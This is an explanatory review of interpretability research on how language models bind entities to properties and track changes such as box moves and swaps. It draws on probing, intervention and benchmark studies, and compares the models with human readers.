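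How models keep several entities and their relations apart is unknown. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possibilities. The model might compress each person and verb into a single vector, such as one for "Alice prepares", and store both vectors at "food". It might put Alice and "prepares" in one slot and Bob and "consumes" in another. Or it might avoid holding two bindings at one position by storing one at "food" and the other at the full stop. Weaker models that can write before answering can avoid the problem by restating the sentence as two simple ones.

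### A grid of entities and relations

Bogdan and Lindsey's characters had one trait each. In the work on cells that they presented at the ACL conference in 2026, Dai and colleagues gave each entity four properties. One of their texts contains these facts:

| | Boot | Radio | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in | Mexico | Japan | Sweden |
| Designed in | Jordan | Brazil | Argentina |
| Exported to | Turkey | France | Australia |
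| Banned in | India | Canada | Spain |

Four countries belong to the radio, so the model must also track which relation links Brazil to it. Dai and colleagues propose that the vector at "Brazil" carries two numbers, one marking the radio as the second entity and the other marking the relation as the second relation. Together they identify a cell of the grid, as a row and a column do in the table. This extends their earlier finding that models number entities in order.

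To look for the grid, Dai and colleagues had another model turn such tables into short stories, 1,000 for each of five subjects. They ran Llama 3 8B on the stories and collected the layer 15 vectors at the properties. They then used partial least squares, a form of regression that finds the directions in which the vectors vary most closely with the two numbers. Two to five directions were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly, but the method could not predict randomly assigned numbers. When they plotted the vectors along the best two directions, the properties formed a rough grid, with entities ordered one way and relations the other. Qwen3 8B gave similar results.

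The grid reflects meaning as well as order. When two relations had similar meanings, such as hating a job and disliking one, the properties attached to them lay closer together in the grid.

#### Changing the cell

To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions by analogy. In one story, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The question was "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The model has to work out from Perm that the question is about where people live, and then find where Jose lives. The researchers avoided prompts that repeat the story's wording, such as "Jose is now living in", because a model could complete these by finding the same words earlier and copying what followed.

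They moved the vector at a property such as "Berlin" to 10,000 points across the plane of the two best directions. The model's score for Berlin was highest in Berlin's own cell and fell smoothly towards the edges. Some plots were missing a cell, probably because two dimensions were too few to separate all twelve. Pushing the vectors along the grid's directions reduced accuracy sharply, whereas pushing them along random directions made little difference.

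Other interventions changed the question. Shifting the relation number at "Perm" lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the same person's property under the next relation. Shifting the entity number at "Jose" also lowered the original answer's score, but raised that of the next person's property. Changing either number at the last token also worked, which suggests that the model combines the two numbers there to find the cell.

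#### How far the grid carries over

Dai and colleagues fitted a projection to stories on one subject, and it gave uneven results on another. The results improved when they added to each vector the average difference between the two subjects for that cell. They conclude that each subject has its own version of the grid, shifted from the others.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the improvement could come simply from using a vector's known cell to move it. Each cell has its own correction, so an experimenter has to know the vector's cell before correcting it, and the correction then moves the vector to roughly where that cell lies in the other subject. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may contain some of the numbers it helps to predict, and in some cases the correction by itself predicted them better than the uncorrected vectors did.

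Tests within a subject are more convincing because they needed no correction. The researchers shuffled the properties of the second and third entities, or left some out. A projection fitted to these altered stories still predicted the numbers in the original stories with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

Dai and colleagues also wrote stories that mention a window, then a glass and a keyboard, and then the window again. They could still read the window's entity number at its later properties. This is relevant to whether a model gives Mirel a new number when a later sentence mentions her hat. Zhou's evidence that models count statements came from the ends of questions, and each person in the main lists had only one statement. At the properties themselves, the models Dai and colleagues studied seem to keep an entity's number across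 several statements.

The probe can also recover bindings that are missing from a model's answers. In one set of texts, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, and the person living in Canada is female. The entity number the probe read at "female" identified the CEO in 94 per cent of cases. In an earlier study, the same model, when asked directly, was right about 56 per cent of the time, apparently because the stereotype of a male CEO interfered.

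Natural text is harder, and on a collection of real documents the projection worked better for passages that resembled its training examples. The study does not explain how a model assigns the numbers, or what happens when a property becomes an entity with properties of its own.

### When a property is another character

Family relations raise that last problem. In "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", Beth is first a property of Alice and then an entity with a daughter. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested 11 open models on texts like this in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. The larger models could infer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, and they did as well with random three-letter strings as with ordinary names.

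Qin and colleagues replaced the vectors at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". The model then treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as her daughter, so the vectors at "Eve" had not recorded that her mother was Daisy. Eve had taken Beth's place in the whole family, including the link stated in the second clause, where the name was still "Beth". The model must therefore represent the place separately from the name. Further tests showed that the two representations add together, like the contents and tags in the binding-ID account.

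Qin and colleagues also tested when a model works out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. They replaced the vectors for the second clause, up to "Carol", with those from a text in which Beth is Alice's mother, which would make Carol and Alice sisters. The models still mostly answered as if Carol were the granddaughter, so the copied vectors held Carol's link to Beth but little about Alice. The models seem to store links between pairs and combine them when a question arrives, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models do not build up a full state of the world as they read. Some answers did follow the copied vectors, mostly in the family texts.

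In another edit, Qin and colleagues made the model's answers contradict each other by replacing the name information in a few of the values it uses to look up Alice's name from her place in the family. The model still gave Beth as Alice's daughter, but now gave Daisy as Beth's mother. The model uses different stored information for the two answers, so a model can be right about a relation in one direction and wrong in the other.

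In a story, a model must also separate what is true from what a picture shows or a character believes. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* reports a further label that does this in three small models. Given "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green", the label marks which colour belongs to which setting and adds to the identity of the cup. Directions that switched a model's answer between reality and one kind of setting also did so for other kinds, such as beliefs and the past.

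### Do the slots and the grid conflict?

The slots and the grid describe different information, and one vector could hold both. Bogdan and Lindsey's probe reads the trait itself, while Dai and colleagues' regression reads the trait's address, which doesn't depend on what the trait is. At "Bob is cool", the vector could contain "cool", an address for the second character, and a copy of Alice's trait, each in a separate direction.

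A relative label such as "previous" refers to a different character each time the text introduces a new one, while "second" always refers to the same character. Relative labels are therefore convenient for comparing neighbours but of little use for finding a character from several pages back. This may be why the model doesn't use the previous-entity slot when it has to recall a fact.

The shared-object sentences are a harder case for the grid, because "food" needs two addresses. Number Alice 1 and Bob 2, and number "prepares" 1 and "consumes" 2. Then "food" belongs in cells (1, 1) and (2, 2), while "drinks" belongs in (2, 1) and (1, 2). If a model simply added the two addresses at each word, it would get the same result for both:

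- food: (1, 1) + (2, 2) = (3, 3)
- drinks: (2, 1) + (1, 2) = (3, 3)

The model could no longer tell who prepares what, so it would have to guess. Qwen3-32B's score near chance is consistent with this, but nobody has yet looked for grid addresses in these sentences. Smolensky's method of multiplying the two vectors would avoid the collision, because the products for "food" and "drinks" fall on opposite diagonals, like the lantern colours before and after the trade. A single vector for "Alice prepares", the first of Bogdan and Lindsey's three suggestions, would also avoid it.

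## What happens when an entity's properties change?

Once Mirel and Tovan trade lanterns, the sentence that gave Mirel a blue one is out of date. A transformer can't revise the vectors it computed for that sentence, but it could build a new representation of the scene after the trade and after each later change. It would then need only the latest representation to answer a question. Alternatively, it could wait until a question arrives to work out who has which lantern. After ten trades, it would then have to do a lot of computation between reading the question and producing the next word.

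### Early evidence for a running picture

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for representations of entities' current properties in two older transformers, BART and T5. Some of their texts were the beaker instructions that Kim and Schuster later found to consist mostly of easy cases. The others were simple text adventures with rooms, chests and keys. In the adventures, a linear probe on T5 got every property right for 97 per cent of entities. It got the whole scene right only 54 per cent of the time in the adventures and 14 per cent of the time for the beakers.

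They also tested whether the models use this information. In one text the first beaker was drained, and in another the second was. They replaced the model's vectors for the second beaker in the first text with those from the second text, so a model that relied on these vectors should treat both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent before the vectors were replaced.

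The copied vectors came from the opening description of the beaker, which comes before the draining. They could still reflect the draining because BART and T5 read their input with an encoder, in which every position can attend to the whole text. The result therefore doesn't show how a model that can attend only to earlier text would handle the draining.

In a better-known experiment, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer that reads in one direction on 20 million random games of Othello. In this board game, each move flips the opposing discs it traps. The model saw only lists of moves, never a board or the rules, but only 0.01 per cent of its top predictions were illegal moves. A probe with a hidden layer could tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate as low as 1.7 per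 cent. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time.

The experimenters then adjusted the model's vectors until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. The model's predictions changed to match the legal moves on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 mistakes on the altered board. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce.

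Linear probes had failed on this model, with error rates above 20 per cent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they failed because the model records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Once the discs were relabelled this way, linear probes could read the board, and adding simple vectors was enough to edit the model's record of it.

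In Othello, the legal moves depend on the board at every turn, so the model always needs the board, whereas a story may never return to Mirel's lantern. Being able to read the board from the model also doesn't show that the model computed it by updating the previous board. Each layer can read only what earlier layers have computed, so updating the board move by move would take at least one layer per move, but this model had only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

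### Every box, or only the one in question?

Tang and colleagues tested the two possibilities in the box task, mainly with CodeLlama-13B and with further checks on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. Their probes read the vector at the last token before the answer, which is "the" in "Box 1 contains the". One set of probes had to identify the box that held each object, and another only had to decide whether each object was in Box 1. These are the results for CodeLlama on objects that the text mentions:

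| What the probes had to read | Accuracy (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which box each object is in | below 30 | about 12 |
| Whether each object is in the box in question | nearly 90 | about 50 |

A third set of probes easily identified which objects the text had mentioned. The vector therefore contained information about the other objects, but not about which box each one was in. Llama 70B showed the same pattern.

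The 90 per cent figure overstates the probes' performance, because most of the objects in a text are not in the box in question. The probes identified 63 per cent of the objects in the box, and only 57 per cent of the objects they predicted to be there actually were.

By the last token the model has read the question and might have discarded a complete record of the boxes' contents that it formed earlier. Tang and colleagues therefore also probed the full stop after the last operation, but the results were no better. The model could also store a box's new contents at the box number in each operation, but probes there found only 29 per cent of the objects for CodeLlama and 51 per cent for Llama 70B, and at most 15 per cent of the objects they predicted were correct.

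After reading the question, the model seems to gather all the relevant sentences at once rather than go through the changes one by one in successive layers. Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach and then receives a watch and an apple. If the model went through the changes in order, it would represent the peach alone in an early layer, the peach and watch in a later one, and all three objects later still. Tang and colleagues instead found that probes for the earlier contents did best at about the same layers as probes for the final contents.

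These probes were linear, and the Othello experiments show that a linear probe can miss information stored in another form, so the low scores can't rule out a full record of the boxes. CodeLlama also seldom lists a box's exact contents after several changes, although the test across layers used only texts that it had answered correctly. Studying the operations separately gives stronger evidence, because that work predicted specific mistakes.

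### Putting, removing and moving

A language model processes "Put the watch into Box 1" much like another line of the opening description. Tang and colleagues traced the attention heads that retrieve an object from each kind of sentence, and found the same four-stage circuit that Prakash and colleagues had described for boxes that never change. The two circuits share many heads at the last token. The heads that first attach an object to its box are mostly different, but they serve a similar function, and exchanging them between the circuits did less damage than exchanging the heads of any other stage. Both circuits also use the same directions in the vector to pass on an object's position in the order.

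The model therefore doesn't have to revise anything when an object goes into a box. It has separate records for the peach and the watch, and it retrieves both.

Removal is harder, because the model has to avoid writing a word that the text has linked to the box. The researchers compared the model's score for "jar" with and without a sentence like "Remove the jar from Box 2". The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, perhaps because it made clearer that the answer should be an object. The jar's score rose much less, so the jar fell in the ranking. The same happened, but more weakly, when the question was about a different box. The model seems to suppress the jar for every box. This does no harm in the original task, because each object is in only one box.

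Tang and colleagues trained probes to locate the signal by classifying each pair of box and object as never present, present or removed. The probes could detect "removed" at two places in the sentence, the word "jar" and the box number. The researchers then erased the directions the probes used, at one place and one layer at a time. Erasing them at "jar" in an early layer made the model list the jar again, along with the other contents of the box, but erasing them at the box number did not. The model therefore uses a tag on the object rather than the more specific information at the box number.

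Word order may explain why the tag is so crude. The sentence mentions the jar before the box, so the model computes the vector at "jar" before it reaches the words that identify which box the jar is leaving. Comparing this sentence with one that names the box first, such as "From Box 2, remove the jar", would test this explanation.

Moving an object combines the other two operations. In "Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1", the model puts a removal tag on the apple and a new record at the number of Box 1. Erasing the tag brings the apple back to Box 0, and erasing the record takes it out of Box 1. The tag suppresses the apple in every box, but only by lowering it relative to other objects. The model can still list the apple in Box 1, presumably because the new record outweighs the tag.

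How the tag affects the final answer is still unclear. Transplanting an entire removal sentence from one text to another changed the answer as a position-based mechanism predicts in only about 15 per cent of cases. There are also signs of a second mechanism that does take the box into account, but it is too weak to override the tag.

### Three failures that the tag predicts

The original box task can't reveal a tag that ignores the box, so Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations that could:

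- The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a pill.
- The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object, and how many of these errors disappeared when the experimenters erased the tag. All figures are percentages.

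| Situation | Errors, CodeLlama 13B | Errors, Llama 70B | Repaired, CodeLlama 13B | Repaired, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from a box that never held it | 84 | 49 | 66 | 59 |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | 56 | 27 | 73 | 74 |
| Removed and then put back | 62 | 1 | 24 | 50 |

The two pills are the most convincing case. A person might also be unsure about the hat, since the writer could have meant to remove it and named the wrong box. The pills leave no such doubt, yet Llama 70B lost track of the second pill in more than a quarter of the texts. Erasing the tag repaired nearly three quarters of these errors in both models, so the tag probably caused most of them.

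The repair rates are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best. The 50 per cent for Llama in the last row is based on only about three errors.

Erasing the tag helped CodeLlama much less when the text put the peach back. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model must also work out that the peach went into Box 0 after its removal, and erasing the tag doesn't supply that order. Llama 70B almost never made this mistake. A later sentence can evidently override the tag in the larger model, which the idea of a global tag does not predict.

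In a story, Mirel and Tovan might both carry lanterns until Tovan drops his in the river. A model that relies on this kind of tag would tend to lose the information that Mirel still has hers.

### Trading lanterns

The operations above all include the name of the object they affect, but the description of the trade at the ferry doesn't mention either colour. Oh and Demberg (2026) studied changes like the trade in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their main example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Next comes an instruction to swap the items of Box S and Box R, followed by a question about what one of the boxes contains. They tested four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

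They propose that the swap leaves the binding IDs of the objects alone and changes only which ID the model looks for. If the swap involves the pairs with tags i and j, a question about tag k leads to tag ρ(k), where

- ρ(k) = j if k = i
- ρ(k) = i if k = j
- ρ(k) = k otherwise

In the lantern passage, Mirel and blue have tag 1, and Tovan and red have tag 2. If we add a third person, Oska, with a green lantern, Oska and green have tag 3. The trade between Mirel and Tovan gives ρ(1) = 2, ρ(2) = 1 and ρ(3) = 3. For a question about Mirel's lantern, the rule converts tag 1 to tag 2, which is the tag on "red". The tags on "blue" and "red" do not change.

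Interchange interventions on 300 pairs of texts support this account. Information about the object went straight from its first mention to the end of the text in later layers, while information about the boxes travelled through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had rewritten the scene at the swap, information about the object should have taken that route too.

Oh and Demberg also transplanted the vector at the full stop after the swap and asked about each box. The transplant mainly affected the answer about one box, whereas a vector that encoded the new state of every box should have changed all the answers. Transplanting the vector at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect, and did so for every box. The results were similar with five boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap.

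The researchers then searched for the heads responsible. In Gemma 2 9B, they found a circuit of 38 heads out of 672. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the circuit got 89 per cent of the answers right, compared with 100 per cent for the whole model and 34 per cent for random sets of 38 heads. Guessing among three objects would score 33 per cent. The circuits in the other models contained between 4 and 11 per cent of the heads and scored 71 to 91 per cent.

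One group of heads in the circuit determines where to read. The researchers took a second text, in which the answer was at a different place in the list, and copied only these heads' attention patterns from it into the model's run on the original text. This greatly raised the score of the object at that place in the original text. When the second text differed only in its objects, copying the patterns had almost no effect, so these heads pass on a location rather than an object.

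Prakash and colleagues inferred the match between pointers and addresses from the model's answers, but Oh and Demberg edited the queries and keys of these heads directly. In Gemma 2 9B, changing either the tag in the query or the tags in the keys moved the heads' attention to the other pair. Changing both left attention roughly where it had been, as expected if the heads compare the query's tag with those in the keys. The pattern was much weaker in Gemma 3 12B. In the Llama models, changing the query had little effect, and the effects of changing both did not cancel out. The evidence that models apply a swap late is therefore more general than the evidence for how they match the tags.

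Only one swap affected the answer in these experiments, so they didn't test the hardest part of the problem, which is undoing several swaps in the right order. Suppose Tovan trades with Mirel and then with Oska, who ends up with the blue lantern. To find this with the remapping rule, the model has to undo the later trade first, going from tag 3 to tag 2, and then the earlier trade, going from tag 2 to tag 1, which leads to blue. If it undid the earlier trade first, tag 3 would stay unchanged, and undoing the later trade would then lead to tag 2, so the model would answer "red".

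### Models that do combine changes across layers

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Pythia and GPT-2 models, mostly small ones, on long series of such changes. The training data consisted of a million sequences, each with 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, written in bare symbols. The models had to give the order of the objects after every rearrangement.

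Many of them learned what Li, Guo and Andreas call the associative algorithm, although the models only approximate it. It relies on the fact that two successive rearrangements can be merged into one without knowing how the objects started out. If Mirel trades with Tovan and then Tovan trades with Oska, the net result is always that Mirel gets Tovan's lantern, Tovan gets Oska's and Oska gets Mirel's. Each layer can merge neighbouring stretches, which doubles the number of changes that a vector covers:

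| Merging layers so far | Changes covered by the vector at the eighth change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 and 8 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 |
| 3 | 1 to 8 |

Seven such layers cover up to 128 changes, more than enough for these sequences. The models' vectors fitted this scheme. Interventions showed that the stretch of text the model no longer needed grew exponentially from layer to layer. The accuracy of probes for the current order also grew exponentially.

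Other models learned a variant that first works out whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, which halves the number of possible answers. With three lanterns, an odd number of swaps leaves exactly one person with their original lantern, while an even number leaves either everyone or no one with theirs. The model then uses merging to find which of the remaining answers is correct. Models that learned this variant usually did worse on sequences longer than those in training. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which method a model learned.

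None of these models showed signs of updating a representation of the world's state one change at a time. Until the last merge, their vectors represent the combined effect of several consecutive changes, not the state itself. This is closer to Tang and colleagues' results than it first appears, but they found no sign in the box task that models combine successive changes across layers, as the models trained on permutations do.

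Tang and colleagues suspect that their models don't need to update the whole scene after each change, because the operations name the objects and the answer always appears in the text. This is plausible for the boxes, since the apple's location depends only on the last sentence about it and the model can ignore the earlier moves. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the swaps in Oh and Demberg's texts name only the boxes, and their models still did not update the whole scene. Training may also matter. Ordinary text seldom requires a model to know the complete order after every change, but Li, Guo and Andreas rewarded their models for this. They leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in natural language.

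### How much can a fixed number of layers track?

The merging scheme needs more layers as the series gets longer, but a trained model has a fixed number. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains the consequences with an example much like the ferry scene, in which Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin and trade in pairs. An earlier proof had shown that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the coins correctly through every series of trades, however long. The paper extends this result to common state-space models, which process text by carrying a running state from one token to the next. A simple recurrent network needs only one layer because it can transform its state more freely at each token.

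The proof assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, as most researchers believe. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve the problems in TC⁰, however long the input. In circuits for NC¹, the number of layers can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so it is outside TC⁰ if the classes differ. With four objects or fewer, a fixed number of layers is enough, using shortcuts that build on counts such as whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

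This limit applies to sequences of unlimited length, and stories are finite. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how long a sequence a model with a given number of layers can handle in problems with a finite set of states. By their construction, 32 layers are enough for up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for about 440,000, so every four extra layers double the length. Adding width is much less effective than adding layers, because the width would have to grow faster than any power of the length.

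An 80-layer model therefore has enough depth for any ordinary story, but the calculation shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will produce them. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) notes that existing theory does not predict which tasks a trained transformer can extend to longer inputs. Two of its tasks look almost the same: recognising strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and recognising strings built from "ab" and "aabb". Yet transformers can be much better at extending one of these tasks to longer strings than the other.

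*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides changes into four levels of difficulty. The story versions here are illustrations:

| Level | In a program | In a story |
|---|---|---|
| A value that never changes | let x = 4 | Mirel has green eyes. |
| A new value that replaces the old one | x = 2 | Mirel paints her lantern red. |
| A new value that depends on the old one | x = x + 5 | Mirel buys five more candles. |
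| Two values that trade places | x, y = y, x | Mirel and Tovan trade lanterns. |

Putting, removing and moving named objects belong to the second level because each operation gives an object a new location regardless of its old one. This supports Tang and colleagues' explanation of why their models can work without combining changes.

The study trained small models on sequences of 8 to 256 changes. Transformers learned the first two levels at these lengths but never fully learned the trades. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, learned the trades at these lengths, and it stayed accurate on the three easier levels when sequences were 250 times as long as the longest in training.

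The study also tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had no special training on the task. They did well on the first two levels, but on the other two their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Length alone can't explain the drop, because the study derived the easy and hard versions from the same sequences, with the same number of variables and changes. The texts packed changes far more densely than fiction does, with up to 64,000 in a row.

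## How well do models track entities, and how do they learn to?

In early 2023, most language models failed to track entities even when each operation only put a named object in a new place. Kim and Schuster gave their box task to GPT-3, the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003, and two sizes of Flan-T5, a smaller model trained to follow instructions. Each prompt included two worked examples. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated a box's original contents, even after those contents had changed. GPT-3.5 followed the changes, and after seven operations on the same box it still listed the exact contents more than a quarter of the time.

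That is well above the accuracy of Kim and Schuster's generous guessing baseline, a program that picks up to three objects at random from those the text has mentioned in the same clause as the box. Kim and Schuster also reported accuracy separately for each number of operations that had affected a box, because a model can answer questions about an untouched box by copying the opening description.

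### Ruling out word associations

Because the contents were random, a model couldn't guess that an object belonged in a particular box. It could still have copied the pattern of the worked examples and filled in new nouns, so Kim and Schuster made sure that no test text had the same number of objects in each box as any worked example.

Another test used two wordings of the task. One has instructions like "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3", and the other describes picking up a furby in Container A and placing it into Container C. The two versions share no words except "the" and "into". When the examples used one wording and the questions used the other, GPT-3.5 did only slightly worse, and only on boxes whose contents had changed more than twice.

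GPT-3.5 could track changes, but not reliably. It beat the guessing program after a few operations, but its advantage soon disappeared as the number of operations grew. It also had more trouble with the variants that leave out the objects' names or their adjectives.

### Does training on code help?

GPT-3.5's training data included much more code than GPT-3's, and people had rated its answers during further training. Kim and Schuster compared six models from the two series to separate the effects of these two known differences. All three models trained on code, including one that had received no human feedback, outperformed the three trained mainly on text. But OpenAI had published little about how it trained these models, so they could have differed in other ways.

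Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, made a cleaner comparison by pairing open base models with versions of the same models that had additional training on code. Code Llama, for instance, is Llama 2 trained on a further 500 billion tokens of code.

The code versions of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, were consistently better than the non-code versions on boxes that had changed. The gains were small for Gemma and the 7-billion-parameter Llama, and neither version of that Llama beat the guessing program on these boxes. The best model overall, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also trained to follow instructions, scored 64.9 per cent on them.

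Additional training on mathematics made little difference on boxes whose contents changed. FLoat, the arithmetic-trained Llama that had done well on boxes that never change, scored 5.9 per cent, compared with 4.3 for the original Llama, and neither was better than guessing. Evidently, a better circuit for retrieving an object is not enough to handle changes.

The code models also had more training overall, which might explain some of their advantage. The mathematics results are only weak evidence against this, because some of the mathematics datasets were far smaller than the code datasets. Kim and colleagues did not compare the code models with models trained on the same amount of additional ordinary text.

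Code plausibly helps because programmers have to know the current value of each variable, so predicting correct code may reward a model for tracking values more often than predicting prose does. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* offers some support. It measured how many steps in short Python functions were ones where changing a variable's value could affect the final output. Many functions scored very high and many very low. To predict the output of a high-scoring function, a model has to follow nearly every step. These results don't show that learning to track values in code helps a model track entities in stories.

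### Stories about tidying a room

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) later found tracking in much smaller models. They thought the box task was more like running a program than reading, so they generated short stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical story, Anna puts a postcard in a box and notices a scarf in a basket. She moves the scarf to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts the watch in the box. The question is where one of the objects ended up.

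The stories had five levels of difficulty, ranging from one object in one container to four objects and four containers. The study tested people only on the first four levels, because a pilot had shown that the fourth was already demanding.

The 48 participants had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. Half of the main questions were open and asked them to name the container, and the other half asked them to choose between two options. They averaged 75 per cent on the open questions and 79 per cent on the two-option questions. From the easiest level to the fourth, accuracy fell from 87 to 65 per cent on the open questions and from 89 to 76 per cent on the two-option questions. These averages exclude participants who scored below 50 per cent on the task in question, so they somewhat overstate the whole group's accuracy.

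Harder stories were also longer, so people might have forgotten the earlier parts. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore asked about objects from different points in the same kind of story. How recently an object had appeared did not significantly affect accuracy, but each step up in difficulty still lowered it. The number of things to follow seems to have mattered more than the length of the text.

### Asking for an answer and reading the probabilities

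The models also faced two kinds of test. The *explicit* test asked a model to write the name of the container. The *implicit* test gave it two ways to continue the story, one of which takes the object from the right container and the other from a wrong one. For a continuation with tokens w₁ to wₖ, the score is

log p(w₁ | story) + log p(w₂ | story, w₁) + … + log p(wₖ | story, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

The model was correct if it gave the true continuation the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time. This test suits base models, which have learned to continue text but not to answer questions.

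The table shows some of the overall results. "Instruct" marks models with additional training in following instructions.

| | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 79 |
| Pythia 70M, base | | 54 |
| Pythia 12B, base | | 90 |
| OLMo 2 1B, base | | 89 |
| OLMo 2 1B, instruct | 55 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 13B, instruct | 66 | |
| OLMo 2 32B, instruct | 94 | |

On the implicit test, a Pythia model with only 410 million parameters did as well as people. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect at every level on both tests. The models' averages include the hardest level, which people did not attempt, so the comparison if anything understates the models' advantage.

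Base models did no better than chance on the explicit test. Instruction training raised the OLMo models' explicit scores by up to 52 percentage points but did not improve their implicit scores, and it lowered the smallest model's implicit score from 89 to 78 per cent. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that this training helps a model express what it can already track. Larger models generally did better, although the 32-billion-parameter OLMo base model did worse than the 13-billion one, perhaps because its developers had changed the training procedure.

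The models also tracked novel entities. Replacing the familiar objects with invented ones such as a "pothlard", or with absurd ones such as a volcano or happiness, changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. The invented words did affect the models' predictions, since the models assigned stories containing them a probability at least 10¹⁷ times lower than the ordinary stories. Because accuracy still barely changed, the models were not relying on associations such as keys being in boxes.

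### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Kim and colleagues found robust tracking only in models with at least 7 billion parameters and a great deal of code training. Pythia 410M is far smaller, and its training data was mostly ordinary text. But the tasks also differ:

| | Box task | Tidying stories |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What does this box contain? | Where is this object? |
| Objects at the start | about 14 | 1 to 4 |
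| Changes | up to 12 | a few |
| Correct answer | every object in the box and no others | one container, or the better of two continuations |

A box's contents can depend on changes described in several sentences. In the published stories, however, the last sentence that places the object always gives its final container, so a model can answer by finding that sentence, without combining changes.

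Some of the implicit items are easier still. In one example, Dora puts a photo in a bag. In the correct continuation, the photo is taken from the bag, while in the wrong one it is taken from a drawer that doesn't appear in the story. A model could choose correctly by favouring words that are already in the text. Some of the harder examples have the same flaw. Pythia 70M scored only 54 per cent, so this preference doesn't guarantee a good result, but it could have helped the larger models. Scoring only the items in which both containers appear in the story would show how much it helped.

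The two studies are therefore compatible. A small model can often identify where one object ended up, but keeping complete lists through many changes takes a larger model and seems to benefit from code. The story results can't show that tracking develops without code, because the training data of both Pythia and OLMo 2 includes code. A better test would train otherwise identical models on equal amounts of text, with and without code, and test them on both tasks.

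The human comparison has a similar limit. The small models matched people who read each story once, under time pressure, before the question appeared, while a transformer can attend to the whole text as it answers. Kim and Schuster argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the description, and reported that they had no trouble with the box task when they could reread it themselves.

Probability scores can mislead in other ways too. BabyLM, a competition for models trained on at most 10 or 100 million words, includes a version of the box task. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that untrained masked models, which fill in gaps instead of continuing a text, scored about 42 per cent on it, far above the nominal level of chance. The scoring method favoured some answers because of their length and common words. The models also did best after five operations and worst after none, the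 reverse of what tracking would produce.

Scores on this version also vary erratically. In *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025), one design scored 29 or 41 per cent depending on the learning rate, but at most 22 per cent when trained on the larger training set. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats the task as supplementary because its scores seem noisier. Drożdż and Heilbron's results are probably more reliable, because their paired continuations have nearly the same length and wording, and their smallest model scored close to chance.

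### Which tests are saturated?

The tidying stories are now too easy to distinguish between strong models, since two open models from 2024 already answer almost all the questions correctly. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) found the same improvement between generations on three other tracking tasks. Older models could follow the tasks through the first steps but often failed after that. GPT-4 and Llama 3 could continue correctly past that point, especially when they wrote out their reasoning.

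In Tang and colleagues' probes, the signal at the box number, which records both the box and the object, weakened as the operations accumulated. This may explain why writing out intermediate results helps, since it shortens the stretch of text over which the model has to preserve that signal.

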